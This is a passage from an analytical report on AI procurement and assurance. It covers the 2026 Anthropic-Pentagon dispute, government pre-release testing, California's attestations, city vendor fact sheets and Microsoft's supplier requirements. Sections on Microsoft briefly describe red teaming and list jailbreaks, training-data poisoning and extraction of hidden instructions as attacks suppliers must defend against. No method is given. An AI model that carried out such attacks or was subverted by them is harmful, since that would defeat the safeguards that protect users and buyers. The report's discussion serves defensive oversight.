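The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That implies it expected at least $2 billion in revenue that year, of which the contract would have been at most 5%. The true share was probably much lower, since many of Anthropic's customers have nothing to do with the government. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but the government did not rebut the figure.

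The contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage. At least $1.9 billion of the threatened yearly loss would have come from sales to other buyers, mainly other agencies and companies that work for the military. Hegseth was in effect trying to impose a flow-down on his contractors' entire business, including the parts the Pentagon was not paying for. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and found that Hegseth had no authority to order one. While the threat lasted, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Buyers outside the federal government could ignore the designation, and California decided to review such designations for itself.

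Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused. If it gave the full ban a one-in-four chance of surviving in court (an invented figure), the expected loss was $500 million out of a possible $2 billion, or five times the yearly value of the contract. It refused anyway, so it either valued the two restrictions very highly or expected to gain something by refusing, such as the goodwill of its staff and private customers.

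Anthropic has not suffered the full harm so far. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin answered that her injunction was the reason. The September ruling brings back part of the harm, because a contractor that cannot use Claude for defence work may not want to maintain a second model for everything else.

The dispute was about restrictions on Claude's use, not testing. The Pentagon was happy with how Claude performed, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", but he wanted fewer restrictions. A buyer can therefore use its purchasing power to push a developer to loosen safeguards as well as to provide more test evidence. GSA tried to get looser safeguards in the March draft of its clause, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes as a response to the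 dispute. A developer that insists on a restriction is in a weak position if its rivals don't, as is an untested seller whose rivals all have test results.

### Testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 to let the NIST centre now called CAISI test their models, and other leading developers joined them in spring 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The agreements are voluntary and do not depend on a sale, and a developer that disliked the findings could still release its model. The developer gets a second opinion from testers who may know things about weapons or hacking that no private company does, and the government learns early what new models can do.

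In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Conner (2026) discusses in *The Many Open Questions*. The order called for a voluntary framework through which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and complains that the administration was classifying the details. The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws.

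Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. It adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Access for 30 days does not have to delay a release by 30 days, because a developer can hand over a nearly finished model while its own staff are still testing it. The wait becomes a serious burden for the developer only if officials can extend it or object at the end.

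### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, before the framework was in place, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Conner recounts. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, the government had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because a company that sells over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

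On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the government had vetted. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that until the news about OpenAI broke, it had been "a big question" whether the government was singling out Anthropic after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such vetting the normal procedure for future models, but cooperated because it thought that was the best way to get a wider release.

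In July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate if developers wait until officials stop objecting, since that requires no formal approval.

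### Is it licensing?

Many commentators have described this as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

The arrangements of 2026 have almost none of the features of an ordinary licensing system, in which a law forbids an activity without permission, applicants can find out what they must show, an official decides, and rejected applicants can appeal. No statute requires a developer to ask permission before it releases a model. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October,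 Conner was still asking which models it covers. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether a model must reach some score or whether the developer only has to hand it over.

The effect is similar to that of licensing. After June 2026, a developer could not count on releasing a powerful model if the government objected, and that is the part of licensing that matters most to its business. Two cases in one month are not much evidence of a permanent system, but officials do seem to want one that covers everybody. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has taken a key role in the testing programme, though the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

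"De facto licensing" is a fair description in that the government can stop a release, but the term may wrongly suggest that a developer can find out how to get permission. A proper licence with published tests would in some ways be easier on developers, because they would know what to fix before they applied. When the standard is secret, a developer has less reason to improve any particular feature of its model and more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

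The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could use this position to extract concessions from a developer, because it can block the developer's revenue. The Pentagon dispute makes this warning more credible. Lin found that officials had already used one security power to punish a company for its public criticism, though the D.C. Circuit thought their security reasons were sound.

### Which pressure worked

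The government applied several kinds of pressure in 2026, with very different results:

| Pressure | What the developer stood to lose | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | At most $100 million a year | Anthropic refused the term |
| Supply chain risk designation and wider bans | "Multiple billions" in 2026, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic still refused, and sued |
| Export controls | The legal right to let foreigners use the model | Anthropic withdrew two models |
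| Informal request | The government's cooperation, and perhaps a similar ban | OpenAI limited its release |

The order to Anthropic relied on export controls. These are legally binding, so the company could not lawfully ignore the order and accept the consequences, as it had with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's decision is harder to explain because it faced only a request. But the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for what turned out to be 19 days. Suppose a new model earns $10 million a day (again an invented figure). A withdrawal of that length would cost $190 million, nearly as much as the Pentagon's two-year agreement, and would leave customers wondering whether the model might disappear again. A request carries more weight when the people making it have just used a legal power on another company, but OpenAI did not say that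 it feared a ban, so the link is circumstantial.

The voluntary framework cannot explain either event, because the administration had not finished writing it. Contracts do not appear to have contributed. A threat to stop buying from OpenAI would have been much weaker than the threat of an export ban.

A contract could still get an advanced model tested. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up restrictions that the company regarded as part of its purpose, and $100 million a year was not enough to persuade it. A test is a much smaller demand. If the contract had a 30% margin and the test cost $1 million (both figures are invented), the contract would earn $30 million a year, and the test would pay for itself if it raised the chance of winning by just four percentage points. A developer with billions in private revenue would probably take a CAISI test to keep a contract of that size, provided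 the agency did not also demand control over when the developer could release the model.

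## California and city governments: attestations and fact sheets

California and many American cities want assurance about the AI they buy, but they rely mostly on what vendors tell them. In March 2026 California's governor told officials to design a statement for vendors to sign, and a coalition that began in San José gives vendors a form to fill in. Researchers checked 39 completed forms and found none that gave both full performance results and an account of how the vendor had tested the product.

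### What California's order would have vendors sign

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026. Its preamble calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. The order gave the Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend "new certifications" for state contracting. These would let companies "attest to and explain" how they prevent the misuse of their technology in three areas:

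- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent
- models that show harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

These "certifications" would be attestations, because the order does not require anyone outside the company to check them. It also does not specify a test, method or score. The order does not direct departments to make the certifications compulsory, but says they "may be incorporated" into contracting where existing law allows.

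According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), California's executive order on AI procurement creates no immediate duties for private companies, but vendors may have to attest and disclose more once the state writes the resulting recommendations into its contracts. This reading is closer to the order's text than two other descriptions. The governor's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), said the order would raise the bar for AI companies that want the state's business. *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes it as establishing new requirements for those companies.

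Suppose two companies sell image generators, one that blocks 99.9% of attempts to make illegal images and one that blocks 90%. The second would let through 100 times as many as the first. But both have a policy against such images and a filter to enforce it, so both could truthfully sign the statement and explain their safeguards.

It would also be hard to catch a vendor in a lie, because a vendor that accurately describes a weak safeguard has not lied. The Justice Department, by contrast, had a strong case against MORSECORP because the company had misreported its score against a fixed list of security requirements.

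Signing an attestation costs very little, so nearly every vendor would do it. Small firms would avoid the expense that CMMC imposed on them, but the requirement would screen out hardly any vendors.

The order also required officials to recommend changes that would stop state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This could hurt a company much more, because it could lose all its state business. Unlike an attestation, a court's judgment is evidence from outside the company. But the judgment comes after the harm, and it may provide very little information about the product the company is selling now.

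### The recommendations due in July

The 120 days ran out on 28 July 2026. At a meeting in May, the California Department of General Services (2026) said it was developing the policy with the Department of Technology and had to give the governor recommendations by the end of July. The state does not appear to have published any, but the order only told the departments to submit them to the governor, so they may exist unpublished. It is unclear whether he received them on time. The preamble of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, cites the March order but does not mention recommendations.

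No tender appears to use the new attestations yet. Under the state's undated guidance, *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, bidders must disclose generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), and contracts must include special terms if the state rates the risk as moderate or high.

The California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025) requires every written tender to tell bidders to notify the state if they will supply generative AI, or if they will use it for work that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or performance of the contract. A bidder that does not disclose this may be disqualified. The state can also reject a bid whose AI presents an unacceptable risk. Disclosure is therefore a condition of award, but the bidder does not have to show that its AI works.

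In 2024 the California Department of General Services asked more of bidders with generative AI than it does now, requiring them to complete a "GenAI Reporting & Factsheet" form. The department's *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025) retired the form in February 2025 without giving a reason.

The state has also tested products itself, according to an April agenda of the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026). In January 2024 it held five competitions for pilot projects, and four state bodies tried the products in a "sandbox" (a closed computing environment) set up for the purpose. The tax department wanted a system that would search its reference materials and suggest answers to taxpayers' questions. Trials like these can show far more than a signed statement, provided the results reach other buyers. More than two years later, the committee's staff were still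 asking how the first five pilots had turned out.

### Reviewing federal supply chain designations

The March order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can "continue to easily procure from that company". The law firm Alston & Bird links the provision to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, but that designation predates the order by almost four weeks, so it may not count as "new". The order does not define "improper" or require the officer to test the product.

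The provision can only protect a designated company's sales to the state, which makes a federal ban somewhat less costly to the company. California can decide what its own agencies buy, but it cannot let a defence contractor use a banned product on Pentagon work. The California Assembly Budget Committee therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as authority to "override federal procurement restrictions".

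### The fact sheet that cities use

San José had its own fact sheet for vendors before it founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023. The coalition is a network of public agencies that share AI policies, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 members. In an article co-written by a San José employee, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for the coalition's fact sheet and standard contract clauses, comparing the details on the sheet to nutrition facts.

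The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 18 fields:

| Field | What the vendor should write |
|---|---|
| Vendor name, system name, overview | Who sells the system, and a short summary |
| Purpose, intended domain | Each function, the settings a buyer can change, and the area of use |
| Training data | How the vendor trained the system, on what data, and whether it obtained the data legally |
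| Test data | The data and conditions of the vendor's tests |
| Model information | The type of model |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, and whether the buyer can stay on the old one |
| Inputs and outputs | What goes in, what comes out, and which other systems it works with |
| Performance metrics | The measures, the current results, and how a buyer can monitor them in use |
| Bias | The biases the system shows, and how it handles them |
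| Robustness | How it handles unusual cases, and whether it learns from human corrections |
| Optimal conditions, poor conditions | When it works best and worst, and what errors it makes |
| Explanation | How it explains its predictions, and who can understand them |
| Jurisdiction considerations, data protection | Relevant regulations, security frameworks and certificates |

Six more questions cover monitoring and human override, managing bias, reporting problems, access for people with disabilities, the company's AI strategy, and studies of the system's bias, accuracy or effect on different groups. For the last, the vendor should say whether it or an independent party has done such a study and whether the agency may see it, including the method and results.

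A buyer with full answers to all these questions would know a good deal about the product. But the vendor chooses the measure and the test data, there is no minimum score, and a vendor without an independent study can simply write "no".

The City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, which preceded the coalition's version, required vendors to specify whether they had calculated their performance figures on the data used to train the model. A model can score well on its training data and still do badly on a city's cases. The coalition's form lacks this instruction, so a vendor can write "internal data" under "Test data" without disclosing whether the model was trained on it.

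### What 39 vendors disclosed

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 completed fact sheets that vendors submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, where 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The team also grouped the answers by theme and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

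Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1. One vendor had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Ten scored a 2, typically for naming a type of data, such as old project files from city permit departments, without naming the cities.

Reporting on performance was worse. The study reports that 21 of the 39 sheets gave no performance results (elsewhere it puts 22 in the lowest category), though most of those 21 mentioned a measure. That leaves 18 sheets, or 46%, with some kind of result. No sheet scored a 3, which required a detailed account of the method as well as the results, and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

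One fact sheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A weak product could score that high by luck on a short test, or on a test of any length if the vendor picked easy questions.

Other vendors answered a different question from the one on the form. When asked about performance, one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure may be useful to a city, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

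The form can make a candid vendor look worse than a vague one. One office chatbot vendor reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, and scored a 2. Another claimed "high accuracy" without giving a figure, and scored a 1. An official with no technical training could easily prefer the second product.

The sample probably makes vendors as a whole look better than they are, because these companies had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. The scoring required judgment, since the researchers had to match a general scale to the questions on the form. But they partnered with the coalition's leaders, who presumably hoped for better results, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of exaggerating the form's faults.

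### Why vendors hold back and what officials do

More than half of the fact sheets contain no performance results. In the theory of voluntary disclosure, vendors report their results because a sceptical buyer treats an empty field as a bad result. But an official who assumed the worst of every vendor that left the field blank would have few vendors left to choose from.

Some vendors also had innocent reasons for leaving answers out. Many vendors build on models from larger developers and cannot see the training data. Others feared a rival could get their answers through a public records request. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. This fear explains why a company would hide its methods, but it is a weaker reason to hide an error rate.

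The main incentive was publicity. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets in a searchable register, and some vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. The coalition's review mainly checked that vendors had completed the form, which they can do without disclosing any results.

Agencies used the fact sheets in different ways. Some officials looked for information on training data or asked whether the product would learn from the city's own records. Another wanted to know only how the product solved the problem, without technical detail. Because the answers were rarely good enough to judge quality, agencies often relied instead on SOC 2 reports (outside audits of a company's data controls) or ISO certificates, neither of which measures a model's errors.

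The sheets were most useful for starting conversations. When one vendor wrote that it controlled bias through "a mandatory human review process", officials could ask who the reviewers were and what they looked for. One official said a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers as a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the coalition should not base a planned quality mark on the sheets alone, and agencies should combine them with audits, pilots or tests.

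When several vendors are competing for a contract, a city can learn a lot from one of them over months of friendly discussion and still be unable to compare its product with the others. The study relied on documents and interviews and did not follow individual purchases to completion, so it cannot show how often a fact sheet changed which product a city bought.

### Purchases that never go to tender

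A city can make a fact sheet a condition of award only if it holds a competition for the contract. Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), and found that cities often get AI without going through the conventional procurement process. A department may buy a subscription too cheap to need a tender, accept a free trial, or find that a supplier has added AI to software the city already uses. In each of these cases, a procurement officer may not get to ask for evidence.

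In a 2018 study that Kuehnert and colleagues cite, Brauneis and Goodman sent open records requests to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about the systems they had bought, such as the data behind them.

Testing is also uneconomic for small purchases. The $400,000 test in the first section paid for itself only if a seller had $2 million of yearly margin at stake. A city department with a $9,000 subscription could not persuade a vendor to spend that much, because the vendor would sell to somebody else if the city insisted.

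Cities can overcome this by buying together. Members of the coalition had contributed more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025. Typically, one government negotiates such a contract and others buy under it without holding their own tender. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Procurement Process* similarly lets local governments buy generative AI office tools under contracts the state has negotiated.

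Shared contracts are probably the best place for a test requirement, even though they take the decision away from the city's own procurement staff. If 300 cities each have $9,000 of yearly margin to offer (an invented figure), the total is $2.7 million, enough to make the test worth taking for a seller with a 20% chance of winning. One group of qualified people could also set the requirement for all 300 cities. Without a test requirement, a shared contract spreads an untested product to all of them.

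### Can public buyers act as regulators?

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of law at the University of Bristol who specializes in public procurement, calls the use of procurement to regulate AI a "regulatory hallucination". He argues that public buyers lack the digital skills to set meaningful requirements or check whether a vendor meets them, so they end up relying on the industry they are supposed to control. He also doubts their independence, since a public body that wants an AI system for its own use is poorly placed to police that use. He would give oversight to an independent authority.

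The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) is more hopeful, calling procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector. Procurement is how AI enters government, so it gives officials a chance to refuse a bad system before it affects anyone. The argument is persuasive, especially for cities, most of which have no AI regulator. But it shows only that procurement would be a good place for a check, and Sanchez-Graells argues that procurement staff may be unable to carry one out.

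IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025, is intended to help cities buy AI. It sets out a process that runs from defining the problem through writing the tender and evaluating vendors to monitoring the contract. A city that followed it would be less likely to buy a product it did not need or to forget to ask about errors. The standard is closer to ISO 9001 than to a NIST test, because it governs how the buyer works and does not measure the product. A city would still need somebody who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The standard is also too new to have produced much evidence on whether cities that use it choose better products.

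The evidence favours Sanchez-Graells on skill. Cities asked for performance figures on a form that hundreds of agencies use, but most vendors in the study gave none. Kuehnert and colleagues had experts score the answers partly because earlier research suggested that procurement staff might lack the knowledge to do so. Better questions would not solve this, because the coalition's questions were already quite good and vendors had little to lose by not answering them.

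There is less evidence about the coalition's independence from vendors. It wants to hold vendors to account but also, in effect, promotes their products to buyers, and these aims conflict. The trust that made one vendor more open could also make an agency reluctant to turn that vendor down. Still, nobody has shown that cities approved bad products to protect a relationship.

Sanchez-Graells's objection is weaker when a buyer uses a test from a body with no stake in which company wins, as the FBI does with NIST. Using such a test still takes some skill, as Virginia showed when it relied on one-to-one scores. A city could do this if a body with the right expertise chose the test and explained which result to ask for. That body would be fairly close to the independent authority Sanchez-Graells wants, except that buyers would enforce its findings.

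No such tests exist for most of what cities buy, but California may help create some. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models and systems for safety risks. His September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria those organizations must meet.

In November the state went further and proposed making outside testing compulsory. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a new report that recommends the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. If California adopts this, developers will be legally required to comply whether or not they sell to the state.

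City buyers could then ask for the testers' findings as well as the vendor's own account, if the testers publish them or vendors agree to share them. They would still need other evidence for ordinary purchases, because a review of whether a model could help someone build a weapon does not measure how often a permit office's software would misread a building plan.

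## Microsoft's requirements for AI suppliers and ISO 42001

Microsoft does not place new orders with a supplier of AI systems until an outside party has checked how the supplier manages its AI. The supplier can meet this requirement with an ISO 42001 certificate, which is based on a voluntary international standard for managing AI. The check mostly covers procedures and paperwork. For about 18 months, suppliers also had to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but Microsoft dropped that requirement in March 2026.

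### How a supplier gets to "Green"

The demand is part of the Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme, which Microsoft's procurement, legal, security and responsible AI staff run together. According to Microsoft's web page *SSPA*, the programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or confidential Microsoft data, or use AI systems, in their work for the company.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the twelfth version, takes a supplier of AI through these steps:

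1. The supplier fills in a profile of the work it wants to do, including what data it will handle, where it will handle them, and whether it will provide AI systems.
2. Microsoft sends it the parts of its Data Protection Requirements that match the profile. The supplier has 90 days to attest that it complies. For AI, the requirements include a part called Section K.
3. The supplier submits outside proof that it meets Section K, either a letter from an independent assessor or an ISO 42001 certificate.
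4. Microsoft's reviewers look at the submission. If they accept it, the supplier's status turns Green.
5. Before an order can go ahead, Microsoft's purchasing software checks that the status is Green and that the supplier has approval for that kind of work.

The supplier must attest again every year. If it misses the 90-day limit, its status turns Red, and Microsoft cannot process new orders for work the programme covers. The programme's staff cannot grant an extension. Under version 12, a supplier's status may also turn Red if it fails to provide evidence or to answer questions about a data incident.

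A new supplier cannot start work without Green status, so the status is a condition of award. For an existing supplier, it is closer to a condition of performance, although Microsoft does not say in the guide that it cancels orders already under way.

Microsoft's software checks each order, so a manager in a hurry cannot easily skip the requirement, whereas a city's procurement officer may never hear about a cheap subscription that contains AI. But the supplier fills in its own profile. If it doesn't declare that it provides AI, and the manager who hired it doesn't notice, the software will not require anything under Section K.

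### What the supplier signs

Version 12 of Microsoft's supplier requirements includes 13 requirements for AI (Microsoft, 2026). Among other things, the supplier must name somebody responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks, monitor them in use and log their failures, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It must also have an incident plan that specifies how long it would take to switch off a feature or return the whole system to an earlier version.

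Some of these duties go further than the federal contract clause. GSA's terms require a contractor to report a material change that makes a model worse, while a supplier to Microsoft must report any change in what the system does and any new information about its accuracy, good or bad. If the system turns out to be unfit for a use the supplier has advertised, the supplier must fix it, withdraw it, or stop advertising that use and tell its customers.

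For each intended use, the supplier must provide evidence of the system's accuracy and define an acceptable range of error. This is the requirement closest to a test result, but the supplier sets the limit for passing. Suppose two companies sell software that summarizes customers' complaints. One declares that up to 10% of summaries may contain a mistake, and 9% do. The other declares a limit of 1%, and 2% do. Only the first company meets its own limit, although the second company's software is much more accurate.

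Microsoft's reviewers examine every answer in which a supplier claims that a requirement does not apply or conflicts with the law or the supplier's contract. They may ask for evidence behind the other answers, but they don't have to. A supplier that simply declares itself compliant with every requirement may therefore attract less attention than one that claims an exception.

Unlike the US government, Microsoft also cannot threaten suppliers with the False Claims Act, which covers claims on government money. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million under that law over its false security score. An employee who knows that a supplier has lied to Microsoft cannot expect a share of a settlement under the Act. Microsoft has to rely mainly on its contracts, Red status and outside assessors.

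### The outside assessment

Microsoft is stricter about AI than about much of the personal data it entrusts to suppliers. A company that processes ordinary personal data for Microsoft on its own computers can sometimes attest to its compliance without an outside check, provided it avoids extra risks such as using subcontractors. If it also provides an AI system, it needs outside proof for Section K, however small the contract.

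The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor must have enough technical training to judge compliance and a suitable professional standing, such as membership of a recognized accounting body, qualification as an ISO auditor, or a privacy or security qualification. These credentials are sensible for checking records and controls, but none of them requires experience in adversarial testing of language models.

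Dranove and Jin's warning about testers paid by the seller applies here too. Version 11 of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) required suppliers that wanted an assessment against Section K to use a firm from Microsoft's list of preferred assessors. Version 12 dropped that restriction, which should make assessments cheaper and easier to arrange but also makes it easier for suppliers to shop around for a lenient assessor.

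Even the preferred assessors compete on speed. SC&H, one of them, offers suppliers compliance in "60 days or less" at a competitive price, well within Microsoft's 90-day limit. The offer appears beside an explanation of the new rules in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (Sefchick, 2026). Fast assessors are not necessarily careless, but their customers want to regain Green status as soon as possible.

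The assessor's letter may not contain any reservations, so a supplier that fails a requirement has to correct the problem before submitting the letter. This is probably the part of the programme most likely to improve what suppliers do, since a company with orders at stake will fix the faults that prevent it from getting the letter. But Microsoft learns very little from the letter, because a supplier that passed at once and one that had to repair a dozen faults send in the same approved template. Similarly, Underwriters Laboratories typically reports only a pass.

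### What an ISO 42001 audit examines

A supplier with an ISO 42001 certificate can submit it instead of the letter. The standard describes an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to control its AI. Microsoft accepts the certificate because it considers the standard a close match for Section K.

*An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024), by the assessment firm Schellman, matches 17 of the 18 AI requirements in version 10 of the DPR to corresponding parts of ISO 42001. The standard covers who is accountable for an AI system, how staff learn about the risks, how the company assesses the system's possible effects on people, how it monitors the system and what it tells customers.

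As with ISO 9001, the auditor reads policies, risk assessments and logs, and asks whether staff follow them. The two companies that summarize complaints could both have a manager in charge, an up-to-date list of risks, and a log of each mistake and what they did about it. Both could then earn the certificate, although one makes mistakes in 9% of summaries and the other in 2%. A good auditor might ask the first company why it had logged so many mistakes, but the audit judges how a company handles mistakes, and a buyer can't learn from the certificate how many it makes.

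A buyer can still learn something from the certificate about whether anybody will deal with a fault. A company that logs its failures and has somebody responsible for them should catch a bad update sooner than one that does neither. To find out how often faults occur, the buyer needs a test.

A certificate may be evidence of good management but cover the wrong part of the business. Microsoft has apparently met this problem with ISO 27001, the information security standard, for which many sellers of online software have to submit a certificate. "Please do not submit a datacenter certification," Microsoft tells them in the guide, because it wants a certificate for the software it is buying, not for the building that houses the servers. The guide contains no similar warning about ISO 42001, so a careful reviewer would have to check whether the certificate covers the AI system on offer.

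### Red teaming from version 10 to version 12

The requirement for which Schellman found "no mapping" in ISO 42001 was red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Microsoft (2024) defined it in version 10 as work in which a group of testers "intentionally probe a system to identify its limitations, risk surface, and vulnerabilities". The requirement read in full: "Supplier must have Red Teaming of AI Systems ..."

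Microsoft asked suppliers only for documents showing that they had a process for red teaming and had dealt with the weaknesses found. It did not specify who should carry out the attacks, what they should try or how long they should spend, and it set no pass mark. Two of a supplier's own engineers working for an afternoon could have met the wording as well as outside specialists working for a month. Assessors who checked the requirement read the records of the attacks and did not have to carry out any themselves.

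This requirement was nevertheless the only AI requirement under which suppliers had to attack their own systems before customers could use them. Most of the others concern documents or faults that are already known. A supplier that had never tried to break its chatbot had to start, and if it found a weakness, it had to deal with it before deployment.

Microsoft (2025) kept the red-teaming requirement in version 11. According to Schellman's supplier guide, *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), version 12 removed it. Microsoft's own text confirms this, as none of the 13 AI requirements in the Spanish edition mentions red teaming, and the Chinese edition (Microsoft, 2026) has the same 13. The key terms still include a definition of red teaming, although the AI section no longer uses the term.

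| | Version 10 (October 2024) | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in total | 70 | 67 | 63 |
| Requirements for AI | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Red teaming before deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of groups that may get worse service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Documented defences against known attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on "prohibited practices" | No | No | Yes |
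| ISO 42001 for sensitive uses | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |

Schellman describes the changes in version 12 as mainly a consolidation, which is accurate for much of the list. Microsoft moved the AI training requirement to the general part of the document and merged two pairs of overlapping requirements, on accountability and on monitoring. It also deleted three requirements and added one. One of the deleted requirements was to have a responsible AI programme, but Microsoft still asks for a document describing the programme as evidence of accountability.

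The other two deletions are harder to call consolidation. One removed red teaming, and the other removed a requirement that suppliers disclose which demographic groups might get worse results from the system and document the reasons for any gap in performance. Microsoft also cut unequal effects on demographic groups from the list of problems that a supplier's risk assessment should help to correct, though the assessment must still consider bias. NIST's findings on face recognition give buyers good reason to ask about performance gaps between groups.

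Version 10 already required suppliers to monitor systems, plan for incidents and assign responsibility, alongside red teaming. The only new AI requirement in version 12 is the ban on prohibited practices, which a supplier can obey without testing anything. Sefchick is therefore generous in interpreting the end of the red teaming requirement as a move from one kind of test towards broader accountability for how suppliers operate their AI.

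Microsoft does not explain the change in its guide. One reason may be that version 12 applies to more companies. Under version 11, only *publishers*, the companies that own or control an AI system, needed outside proof for Section K. Version 12 also covers *deployers*, which configure, host or run AI systems that may belong to others. A deployer could test the finished system by attacking it, but might be unable to fix a weakness in another company's model. Microsoft could have dealt with this by keeping the requirement for publishers only.

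The deletion may affect suppliers less than it appears to. They must still document their defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), poisoned training data and attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. An assessor could reasonably ask how a supplier knows that these defences work, and the most convincing answer would be that people had tried to get past them. Suppliers can now turn Green without red teaming, but individual parts of Microsoft can add their own conditions, so a team buying a risky system can still require it.

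### The certificate for sensitive uses

Until version 12, Microsoft required suppliers to hold ISO 42001 certification if their AI systems had a *sensitive use*, meaning that the systems could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, injure somebody, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's examples in version 11 included credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and risk scores for criminal courts. Other AI suppliers could choose an independent assessment of Section K instead. Microsoft introduced the rule in version 10, which Schellman dates to 23 September 2024, the year after the standard was published.

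Oddly, Microsoft asked for weaker outside evidence of red teaming from suppliers whose mistakes could do more harm. Section K required red teaming, so an assessor working through it would have checked a supplier's red teaming records. ISO 42001 had no such item for an auditor to check. A company that sold Microsoft a tool for summarizing meetings might therefore have had an outsider look at its red teaming, while a company that sold a system for diagnosing disease could submit a certificate that didn't cover it. Both companies still had to attest that they had done red teaming.

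Schellman notes that the gap in ISO 42001 is only partial. Red teaming would help a company with the risk assessments that the standard requires, and the standard also requires the company to meet "appropriate requirements" before it deploys a system. A conscientious company might decide that these should include red teaming, and a good auditor might press it to do so. But a company that decided otherwise would have a strong argument that no provision of the standard required red teaming.

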